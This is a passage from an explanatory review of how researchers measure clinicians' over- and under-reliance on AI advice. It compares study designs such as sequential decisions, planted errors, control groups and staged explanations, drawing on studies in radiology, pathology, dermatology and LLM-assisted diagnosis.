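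This is an association, because Chanda and colleagues did not control which answers appeared to have support. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already convinced may have read the passages more generously. Chanda and colleagues told physicians, in the instructions and again above every rating, to judge the passages separately from whether they believed the answer, but people may not be able to do that. Some wrong answers may also have been plausible enough that physicians both rated their passages as supportive and switched to them. Even so, the difference in RSR is large, and the 95% confidence intervals (17% to 53%, and 79% to 100%) do not overlap. The physicians saw the answer and the citations together, so the data cannot separate their effects. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that attaches good, irrelevant or contradictory passages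 to right and wrong answers, which could test whether apparent support causes the switching.

### One number of lost answers, several rates

Physicians may have given up 17 right answers because of CORA's wrong advice, and the rate of over-reliance depends heavily on how it is calculated. The 17 are 2% of all 736 decisions, 8% of the 219 disagreements, and 35% of the 48 cases in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The traditional view also counts as over-reliance the 44 cases in which both were wrong from the start, which gives 61 of the 92 cases with wrong advice, or 66%. Researchers have published rates of all four kinds.

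The "7% automation bias" in Rosbach and colleagues is a share of all AI-assisted decisions. Their 28 experts each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI, for a total of 560 assisted estimates. The researchers scored an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of genetic test. In 38 cases (7% of the 560), an expert who had been right alone followed wrong AI advice and gave a wrong estimate. But the 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, and in those cases wrong advice could not have cost the expert a right answer.

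In the largest study in the comparison, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 images of skin lesions from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", before and after seeing advice that was wrong for five of the images. The table compares right answers lost after wrong advice in four studies.

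| Study | Right answers lost | Share of all decisions | Share of cases where the clinician was right and the AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 17 | 2.3% of 736 | 35% of 48 |
| Küper and colleagues | 82 | 1.5% of 5,352 | 14% of 569 |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 38 | 6.8% of 560 | Not reported |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 12 | 0.2% of 5,264 | At least 30% |

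The lung pathology study has the lowest rate in the third column, but the AI there was wrong in only 2.3% of readings, so the pathologists rarely had the chance to follow an error. They gave the right diagnosis in 26 of the 120 readings with wrong AI output. Even if they had also been right in all 26 without the AI, they had at most 39 right diagnoses to lose, and they lost 12. To estimate how many patients the AI's errors will harm, a hospital needs the share of all decisions, but the last column is a better measure of how well clinicians resist an error when the AI makes one.

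The choice of scale can matter as much as the denominator. In Rosbach and colleagues, the experts' average distance from the true percentage was smaller with AI, falling from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when experts followed the AI across the 25% line, 29 moves were to the right side and 38 to the wrong side, so judged by that line, the advice appears to have done more harm than good.

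### Keeping a wrong answer

In Küper and colleagues' study, the dermatologists barely used the advice. They kept a right answer against wrong advice 85.6% of the time (RSR), which looks like sound judgement, but switched from a wrong answer to correct advice only 10.0% of the time (RAIR). They kept a wrong answer against correct advice 1,245 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 82 times. Their accuracy rose only from 64% to 65%, although the AI was right about 79% of the time and the researchers had told them it was 80% accurate.

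The low RAIR is partly a result of the scoring. The researchers counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong, whether the lesion was malignant or benign. A dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion crossed to the AI's side of the scale but still counted as having kept a wrong answer. The same rule could lower RSR, because someone who moved from 20 to 45 on a benign lesion counted as having lost a right answer while still leaning towards "benign". But the weight of advice does not depend on these cut-offs, and it averaged only about 0.1, slightly higher for correct advice than for wrong advice, so the dermatologists did move very little.

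In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) found a similar tendency across more specialties. They combined six sets of results from over 300 medical professionals, who read knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy images or videos. All recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer 28% of the time and otherwise kept their own. The switching rate ranged from 13% for knee MRI to 44% for spinal X-rays.

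Cabitza and colleagues report a log-odds ratio for keeping versus correcting a wrong answer, with a pooled value of 0.56 in their text and 0.70 in their table. Either value means that when the AI was right and clinicians were wrong, they kept their wrong answer nearly twice as often as they corrected it. That corresponds to a RAIR of roughly 35%. Their figures for wrong advice correspond to an RSR of a little over 80%. Only the X-ray readers corrected their mistakes more often than they kept them, but there were just seven of them and they judged 12 images each.

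The same researchers also propose an overall score called Appropriate Reliance, on which the six groups averaged 28%, which they class as "poor". The score is calculated over all decisions, including those where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. A case in which both were right counts as a success only if the clinician became more confident. The AI contradicted the initial decision in 27% of cases, so clinicians who handled every disagreement perfectly, but became no more confident when the AI agreed with them, would score about 27% and also be classed as "poor". The 28% therefore does not mean that clinicians relied inappropriately on the AI in the other 72% of cases.

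Under-reliance was more common than over-reliance in both the dermatology study by Küper and colleagues and the six pooled studies. It was also more common by count among the physicians using CORA, who kept 61 wrong answers despite correct advice and gave up 17 right ones after wrong advice. However, the rates of the two errors were almost identical, at 36% and 35%. When an AI is right in most disagreements, clinicians have more chances to under-rely than to over-rely. Researchers have still paid more attention to over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found 13 experiments that measured it directly and eight that measured under-reliance.

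### Committing to an answer may make people keep it

Clinicians who have to record a decision before seeing the AI's advice may stick to it because they feel bound by it or do not want to reopen a finished task. If so, the sequential design reduces the reliance it is supposed to measure, and some of the under-reliance in these studies comes from the method.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of recording a decision before seeing AI advice. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs, each for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the output and could revise. Final answers matched the AI's 91% of the time in the group that saw its output from the start and 89% in the group that answered first.

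The two-point difference is more important than it may seem, because the radiologists and the AI would have agreed on most findings anyway, since most were absent. The eight radiologists who recorded their answers first revised only 70 of 10,560, which was 5% of those that had differed from the AI's. Before these revisions, roughly 12% of their answers must have differed. If the other group would also have differed on about 12% when working alone, seeing the AI's answers from the start lowered that to 9%, removing a fifth to a quarter of the disagreements. This estimate is rough, since each agreement rate has a standard error of one percentage point and the groups were small, but it suggests that recording an answer first can greatly reduce reliance on the AI.

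The effect on accuracy depended on whether the AI was right. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at findings on which they expected radiologists to agree, where the reference standard was most dependable. When the AI was right, radiologists who saw its output immediately were 96% accurate, compared with 94% for those who recorded their own decision first. When it was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. A sequential study may therefore overestimate RSR and underestimate RAIR for a clinic where the advice appears immediately. Küper and colleagues and Cabitza and colleagues both used the sequential design, so their results could overstate under-reliance in such clinics.

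But committing to an answer first does not always stop people from changing it. The physicians using CORA also gave their own answers first, and they corrected 64% of their mistakes when its answer was right. They reconsidered one question at a time and had to rate the cited passages before giving a final answer. The radiologists had 33 answers to revisit for each X-ray and often spent little time on them. The AI gave them only its verdicts and confidence scores. How much people reconsider probably depends on what they have to do after seeing the advice.

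Researchers can avoid the commitment by collecting the unaided decision on a different day, as both pathology studies did, but people's answers vary from day to day. Even without advice, an expert might estimate 27% tumour cells in one session and 23% two weeks later. If the true figure is 27% and the AI's is 20%, she would appear to have followed the AI across the 25% line. Some of the 38 cases of automation bias in Rosbach and colleagues may have arisen this way. The same problem affects their average reliance score of 0.51, because their version of the weight of advice counts movement in either direction as reliance. The expert who went from 30% to 25% when the AI's estimate was 50% would score 0.17, although she moved away from the advice.

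### Second thoughts and small numbers

A second look can change a decision even if the advice has no effect. The sequential design allows a partial check for this. If a clinician abandons a right answer that the AI shared, or corrects a mistake that it also made, the AI's answer probably wasn't the reason. Such changes were rare. Küper and colleagues found nine among the 3,399 cases where the dermatologist and the AI were both right or both wrong at the start. Physicians using CORA abandoned six of the 473 right answers that it shared. But people have little reason to reconsider when the software agrees with them. Disagreement may prompt them to look at the case more carefully, which could lead to a correction whatever the quality of the advice. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate CORA's effect from this kind of reconsideration. Doing so requires a control group that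 takes a second look without the advice.

RSR is also calculated from few decisions, and the number falls as AI improves. The 48 decisions in Chanda and colleagues came from 46 physicians, about one each, so the study can't show which physicians resist wrong advice well. Even for the whole group, the 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 78%. If clinicians are right 80% of the time, the AI is right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the clinician will be right and the AI wrong in only 4% of cases. Collecting 50 such cases would take 1,250 decisions, which is one reason researchers plant errors in the advice.

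Finally, the sequential design changes the behaviour of clinicians like Dr Costa, who accepted the advice without opening the chart. He has to give his own answer before he sees any advice, so researchers can't observe the kind of acceptance that worries hospitals most. The results apply best where clinicians already work in this order, such as when a radiologist reads a scan and then consults the AI for a second opinion. If the advice is on the screen when the doctor opens the record, researchers need to compare clinicians who see it with clinicians who don't.

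## Control groups and planted errors

To compare decisions made with and without the advice, researchers randomly assign clinicians or cases to the two conditions. Apart from chance, the two sets of decisions should then differ only because of the advice. Clinicians don't have to record their own answer before seeing the advice, so someone like Dr Costa can still accept it without working through the case.

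A study that has everyone answer before seeing the AI's advice can miss the harm that misleading advice does. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which trainee teachers who saw misleading recommendations straight away did worse than a group without AI, while those who had to judge for themselves first did about as well as that group.

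In a sequential study, a control group can also separate the effect of advice from that of a second look if it looks at each case twice with no advice in between. Subtracting the control group's changes from those of the group with advice leaves the effect of the advice. This correction can matter. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians gave up 46 correct diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, even though the AI had agreed with 33 of them. If both groups decide only once, there is no second look to correct for.

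### From 80% correct to 50%

Suppose that, on cases where the AI is wrong, clinicians are right 80% of the time without advice and 50% of the time with it. The net harm is 30 percentage points. If the advice turned no wrong answers into right ones, it misled about 37.5% of the clinicians who would have been right without it (30 of every 80).

But some may have moved the other way. A doctor who was about to discharge a patient might see wrong advice to discharge, find the stated reasons weak, look at the X-ray again and admit him. If wrong advice led five of the other 20 clinicians to the right answer, then 35 of the 80 must have lost theirs (44%). At the extreme, all 20 gained a right answer and 50 lost one (62.5%). In general, if u is the accuracy without advice and v is the lower accuracy with wrong advice, the share of right answers lost lies between

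(u − v) / u and min(1, (1 − v) / u).

The control group cannot narrow this range, because each clinician decides each case either with advice or without it. An evaluator never sees both decisions, so cannot tell which clinicians the advice misled. Measuring relative self-reliance, the share of correct initial answers that clinicians keep against wrong advice, also requires both decisions. Here an evaluator could say only that the equivalent figure is between 37.5% and 62.5%.

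The example also shows that clinicians can accept wrong advice without being influenced by it. For a yes/no decision, 50 of the 100 clinicians accepted the wrong advice, but 20 would have made the same mistake without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, counted every answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. By that rule, 50% of the clinicians in this example who saw the advice would have automation bias, and so would 20% of those who did not see it.

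Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*, compared treatment choices made with and without AI by 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Each clinician chose treatments for nine past patients with acute respiratory failure, the first three without AI. For the other six, a real model estimated how likely it was that the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When the researchers had classed a prediction as potentially harmful (about 89% of these predictions were wrong), clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without seeing it and 50% of the time when they saw it.

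Clinicians' accuracy fell by a net 12 percentage points with the AI. If no wrong decisions became right, 19% of the right decisions became wrong. Clinicians working alone were already wrong 38% of the time, so most of their errors with the AI would probably have happened anyway. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also have contributed to the drop.

Another group in the same study saw a message that the model "defers to you" instead of the harmful predictions. These clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% when no AI was involved. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition. A control group should therefore work without any AI, because a system that visibly withholds its advice can still affect decisions.

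### How researchers plant errors

A good system makes few mistakes, so researchers often plant some. For a yes/no task they can reverse the advice, as in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026), where 6 of 24 recommendations about chest X-rays were the opposite of the correct one. Writing wrong advice for an open-ended diagnosis takes more work. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues supplied X-ray findings to support each wrong diagnosis and asked six more radiologists to check that all the advice was plausible. For *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), ChatGPT drafted the cases and the wrong recommendations, and a physician confirmed which recommendations were correct.

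Planting errors lets researchers randomise whether the advice on each case is right. One doctor sees an X-ray with correct advice and another sees the same X-ray with wrong advice, so the difficulty of the case can't explain a difference between their decisions. The Pavia study could not rule out case difficulty as an explanation.

The most informative design gives each case to three groups. Suppose that accuracy is 80% without advice, 90% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice:

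| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice and no advice | +10 points | Benefit of correct advice |
| Wrong advice and no advice | −30 points | Harm of wrong advice |
| Correct advice and wrong advice | 40 points | Benefit and harm added together |

Many studies have only the last comparison. A 40-point gap shows that the advice influenced decisions, but it could combine a 10-point benefit with a 30-point harm, or a 35-point benefit with a 5-point harm. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a scoping review, found 13 studies that reported results separately for correct and incorrect advice. In those studies, wrong advice often lowered diagnostic performance.

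### Two early studies of X-rays and mammograms

Gaube and colleagues gave eight chest X-rays to 265 physicians, 138 of them radiologists and the rest trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two, chosen at random. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants believed it came from an AI and others believed it came from an experienced radiologist. The researchers told them that the source performed as well as experts.

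Radiologists were about 40 points more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38 points. Because the researchers randomised the advice within cases, this is good evidence that the advice influenced the physicians' answers. The true effect on diagnosis may be larger, since the scoring treated any rejection of wrong advice as a correct answer, even if the physician's own diagnosis was wrong. The stated source of the advice made no significant difference to accuracy, although radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI.

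The study also found that radiologists accepted about half of the wrong advice they received, while the other physicians accepted about 62%. Among radiologists, 28% accepted both pieces of wrong advice and 28% rejected both. Gaube and colleagues conclude that some physicians were consistently susceptible, but two cases each are too few to show this. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each error, 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both, which is close to the 28% observed for each.

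Without an unaided group, nobody can tell how many of these physicians would have missed the diagnosis anyway. Correct and wrong advice led to very different results on two X-rays where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of a lung, places where readers often miss things. Correct advice may have helped on those X-rays as much as wrong advice hurt. The results therefore show that physicians accepted errors and that the advice influenced them, but not how often they abandoned a sound judgement.

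*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an even larger gap. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was an AI system as they rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
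|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had AI suggestions throughout, so the first column of percentages does not show their accuracy without AI. Each radiologist also saw different mammograms with wrong suggestions than with correct ones, so the gap measures the AI's influence only if the two sets were equally difficult. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a drop of 60 points. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, which is further evidence of influence. But the study can't show how many errors the wrong suggestions caused, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions.

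### Language-model advice with errors in it

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them had the original recommendations, and the other half had a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

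Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages understate the effect of an error on someone who sees it, because they include cases with sound advice and participants who did not consult ChatGPT. If the errors made no difference to the three cases with sound advice, the adjusted drop on the other three was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and only around 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors affected only those participants, their drop on those three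 cases was roughly 40 points. Both figures are rough estimates.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the advice influenced physicians. But the control group received correct advice rather than none, so the trial compares correct advice with wrong advice, as Gaube and colleagues did. Some of the difference between the groups therefore comes from correct advice helping the control group. Qazi and colleagues attribute the whole drop to automation bias, but showing that would require knowing how the same physicians would have scored without ChatGPT.

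### Labels that evidence contradicted

Unlike the studies so far, *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave physicians feedback on whether the advice had been right. In two online experiments, 223 physicians treated patients with an invented disease, using an invented drug described as still in development. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician saw only the label, chose whether to give the drug, and then learned whether the patient recovered.

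The labels had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, physicians rated how well the drug worked for each type of patient, from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled lowly sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
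| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels were unrelated to recovery, so the differences between the two types of patient are evidence that the labels influenced both treatment and beliefs. Given the programmed recovery rates and the treatment choices in the first experiment, about 65% of "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others. Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable were no more influenced by its labels when deciding whom to treat.

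This is closer to over-reliance than the earlier results, because the physicians kept following the labels even though the recoveries contradicted them. It still doesn't meet the usual test for over-reliance, because the physicians knew nothing else about the patients and so had no clinical judgement of their own to abandon. The treatment rates also include the first few patients, when the physicians had no reason to doubt the labels. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system may have been a reasonable response to an unfamiliar disease. The final ratings are harder to justify, because each physician had seen 60 outcomes by then.

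There were no unlabelled patients either. The labels can account for the 20-point difference between the two ratings of the useless drug, but we can't tell whether the AI caused both ratings to be so far above zero. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the physicians might have done so without any AI.

### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Some newer studies do include decisions made without AI. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed mammograms alone, then with a commercial AI tool six weeks later. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results, published in July 2026. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral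 aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, also with and without AI.

The table shows results on cases where the AI was wrong. For the brain scans, "correct" means rating a scan as unremarkable when the AI had marked a false aneurysm. The last column assumes that nobody changed a wrong answer to a right one.

| Wrong advice | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Right answers lost |
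|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful predictions, Jabbour and colleagues | 62% | 50% | 19% |
| Cancers missed by the AI, Taib and colleagues | 71% | 39% | 45% |
| False alarms on mammograms, Taib and colleagues | 21% | 39% | Net gain |
| False aneurysms, inexperienced readers | 63% | 23% | 63% |
| False aneurysms, moderately experienced readers | 60% | 47% | 22% |
| False aneurysms, very experienced readers | 63% | 63% | None |

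All three groups of brain-scan readers performed about equally well without AI, so unaided skill does not explain why their results differed with it. However, each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and a reader who stops calling a scan unremarkable may not have diagnosed an aneurysm. The very experienced readers' figure stayed at 63%, but equal numbers of their readings could have changed in each direction.

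The mammography results are more puzzling, because readers became more accurate on healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged. Taib and colleagues suggest that readers may dismiss false alarms more easily than they catch cancers the AI has missed. But readers who had simply become more reluctant to recall anyone would also catch fewer cancers and wrongly recall fewer healthy women. They always read without AI first, so a change over the six weeks could have contributed. A control group that read the mammograms twice without AI would help settle this. The eye tracking suggests that the AI had some influence, since readers looked less often and for less time at the cancers it had missed, but these differences were small.

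Clinicians can also use wrong advice without accepting it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 critical care physicians to choose fluids and drugs to support blood pressure in difficult sepsis cases. A real model supplied the advice, and each physician decided one randomly chosen case without advice. Five experts who never saw the AI's output had rated every possible treatment.

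One group of physicians saw a single recommended treatment and chose it in 27% of decisions. Physicians without advice chose the same treatment in 8% of decisions. The advice therefore more than tripled how often physicians chose that treatment, even though agreement was low. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

When the recommendation was poor, however, physicians tended to choose a plan one step away from it, such as one with the same fluids but a different drug decision. Such plans rose from 26% of decisions without advice to 39% with it, although this increase could be due to chance. These plans were far more likely to be among the best treatments than plans further from the AI's. Physicians who saw a recommendation chose one of the best treatments 56% of the time, but would have done so only 32% of the time if they had always followed it. Physicians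 without advice did so 47% of the time, which was not significantly different. A study that recorded only whether physicians accepted the advice would have missed these adjustments.

### Would clinicians behave the same with a better AI?

Half of the cases in the trial by Qazi and colleagues contained errors, a rate no hospital would knowingly accept in a real system. Overall accuracy in such a trial is a poor guide to whether a real system would help. In the earlier example, correct advice raised accuracy from 80% to 90% and wrong advice lowered it to 50%. Overall accuracy therefore falls from 80% to 70% if half of the advice is wrong, but rises to 88% if only 5% is wrong and clinicians respond in the same way.

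So researchers should report results for correct and wrong advice separately, and anyone applying them to a hospital should weight them by the accuracy of that hospital's own system. That calculation assumes that clinicians respond to rare errors as they do to common ones. However, they may become suspicious after noticing several mistakes, but stop checking if they see only one a month. A trial with many errors could therefore underestimate how likely clinicians are to accept wrong advice in practice. Clinicians may also be more careful with real patients than in an online study, which would have the opposite effect. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a narrative review, warns against applying the figures from Dratsch and colleagues directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

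Other design choices also affect how many planted errors clinicians accept. Starting with a run of correct advice, as in Pavia and the study by Dratsch and colleagues, may build trust before the first error. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* avoided a long run of correct advice by putting two errors in each block of eight cases and randomising the order.

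Planted errors need to be plausible, because an absurd recommendation tests only whether clinicians are paying attention. An expert must also be able to detect the error from the information on the screen; otherwise, accepting it doesn't show carelessness. Using a real model's mistakes makes the errors realistic but ties them to particular patients. Researchers then also need clinicians' decisions on those patients without AI advice, to account for how difficult the cases are.

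Participants also respond to what researchers tell them about the AI. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), students classified invented tissue samples after being told that the AI was 20% wrong, told that it was 80% correct, or told nothing about its accuracy. The first two descriptions are equivalent, but the study found that the error warning made students less likely to adopt the AI's bias.

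*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested 72 physicians using ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the views of three other language models. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 points higher than that of physicians without this information (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the group saw the accuracy figure and the ratings together, the trial can't show which one helped. The overall score also doesn't show whether physicians rejected more errors or made better use of the correct advice.

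### Errors and real patients

The studies by Jabbour and colleagues and by Gaube and colleagues used past patients' cases, so a wrong answer could not hurt anyone. Both were exempt from full ethical review. Jabbour and colleagues told participants that they were withholding some details of the study's purpose to avoid biasing the answers. Planting errors in live care would be much harder to justify, because a clinician who missed one could harm a patient who had never agreed to the risk. Telling clinicians to watch for planted errors would reduce the danger but also change the behaviour under study.

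A hospital can instead randomly assign clinicians or patients to have the advice switched on or off, and wait for the system to make errors. This creates a control group without adding any mistakes, but patients are still exposed to the system's own errors, and someone has to establish afterwards which advice was wrong. The method also needs many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 50%, a trial needs about 40 cases with wrong advice in the group that sees it and 40 comparable cases in the group that doesn't. Across both groups, that means roughly 1,600 patients if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and about 8,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

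## Decisions recorded before and after an explanation

Many systems explain their advice, partly so that clinicians can reject it when the explanation is bad. But an explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing. To test the effect of explanations, researchers add a third decision to the sequential design, which the clinician makes after seeing the explanation.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) distinguishes two common forms of explanation. A feature-based explanation shows how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction, for example as a score for the patient's age or oxygen level. For an image, it is usually a heatmap, which colours the regions that mattered most. An example-based explanation shows similar cases, such as past patients and their diagnoses. Language models can also write a justification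 in prose. An explanation is another output of the system, as *Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022) points out, so it can be wrong even when the advice is right.

### Three decisions on one case

Suppose Dr Brandt examines a patient and records "discharge". The software displays "admit", and she records "discharge" again. The software then shows that a low oxygen reading and a high inflammation marker pushed the prediction towards admission. She looks at both results again and records "admit". The explanation apparently changed her decision, since she had kept to "discharge" after seeing only the prediction.

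Neither the Pavia study nor the test of CORA could separate these effects, because clinicians did not give an answer after seeing the advice and before seeing the explanations or citations.

Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues used the staged design with heart tracings (ECGs). Of 44 cardiology residents and specialists in Siena, 21 followed the full sequence on 20 tracings. They wrote down a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis, revised their own if they wished, read a short written explanation and gave a final diagnosis. The other 23 saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, so they made only two decisions, before and after the explanation. The AI was simulated and gave the right diagnosis 70% of the time. A cardiologist wrote the 20 explanations and made eight of them wrong or partly irrelevant. Participants believed that the software had produced the explanations.

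After seeing an explanation, a clinician who rejected the AI's advice may accept it, and one who accepted it may return to her own answer. An explanation can also affect a clinician's judgement when she and the software agreed from the start, a case that relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) leave out. If both favoured pneumonia, but the heatmap offered as an explanation highlights a cable lying across the patient's chest, she may start to doubt the diagnosis itself.

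### Equal agreement, different judgement

Counting how many clinicians moved towards the advice after the explanation is not enough. An evaluator has to compare acceptance before and after the explanation separately for correct and wrong advice. Four results are easy to interpret:

| Acceptance of correct advice | Acceptance of wrong advice | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stays the same | Better discrimination: clinicians recognise more of the good advice |
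| Rises | Rises | Persuasion: the explanation makes any advice more convincing |
| Falls | Falls | General doubt: the explanation puts clinicians off the system |
| Stays the same | Falls | Error detection: the explanation exposes bad advice |

Suppose the admission software advises on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. After seeing only the predictions, clinicians accept 60 of the 80 correct recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The hospital then tries three types of explanation:

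| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Agreement rate | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70% | 70% |
| Explanation A | 68 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 78% | 78% |
| Explanation B | 64 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 78% | 70% |
| Explanation C | 60 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 62% | 78% |

Explanations A and B both raise the agreement rate by eight points. With A, clinicians accept more good advice and no more bad advice. With B, they accept more of both, and the four extra errors cancel out the four extra correct decisions. Explanation C lowers the agreement rate but helps as much as A, because clinicians catch 18 of the AI's 20 errors.

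Accuracy is a better guide than agreement here, but it can mislead too. If an explanation raised clinicians' overall acceptance rate by ten percentage points, they would accept 68 correct recommendations and 12 wrong ones. Their accuracy would rise from 70% to 76%, even though they caught fewer of the software's errors. When the software is usually right, almost anything that makes people follow it more often will improve their average results.

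### Sixty-five ultrasound images, three times

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) used the staged design in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* to study estimates of how far a pregnancy had progressed. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar each judged 65 ultrasound images of a fetal head, first without AI. At least 24 hours later, they judged the images again with a model's prediction, given as a range of about two weeks, such as 18 to 20 weeks. After at least another 24 hours, they judged them a third time with both the prediction and an explanation.

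The explanation used examples and heatmaps. It matched regions of the new image to similar regions in the model's training images. If part of the head resembled part of a 30-week fetus, the match counted towards an estimate of about 30 weeks.

| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement (estimate within the model's range) | 35% | 70% | 73% |
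| Weight of advice | | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The prediction doubled agreement and cut the average error by about a third. The explanation added little, and of its effects in the table, only the small rise in confidence was statistically significant. Both weights of advice are measured from the unaided estimate, so 0.71 is the combined effect of the prediction and explanation. The clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's predictions, which had an average error of 9.4 days.

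Individual participants' agreement with the model changed by large amounts in opposite directions, which the averages do not show. One participant's agreement rose from 49% to 98% after the explanations appeared, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. They reported that seeing which parts of the image the model used had improved their trust and understanding. Another participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. The explanations had made this person "lose interest in what the algorithm thought", to the point of not revealing its predictions. Two others agreed with the model on every image in both stages, so explanations could not have raised their agreement.

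Greater agreement does not explain every improvement. A third participant's error also fell by 7.1 days, but their agreement rose only from 29% to 37%. Some of that improvement may have come from estimates that moved closer to the model's range without entering it, or from the participant getting better at the task.

Participants who said the explanations helped tended to be those whose error fell (the correlation between perceived helpfulness and change in error was −0.74). But nothing Nicolson and colleagues recorded before the third stage, including age, experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used those facts to decide who should see explanations.

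Explanations didn't increase trust either. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, a change that could easily be chance. Participants also became less comfortable with the idea of using such software in their own practice, from 4.3 at the start of the study to 3.5 at the end.

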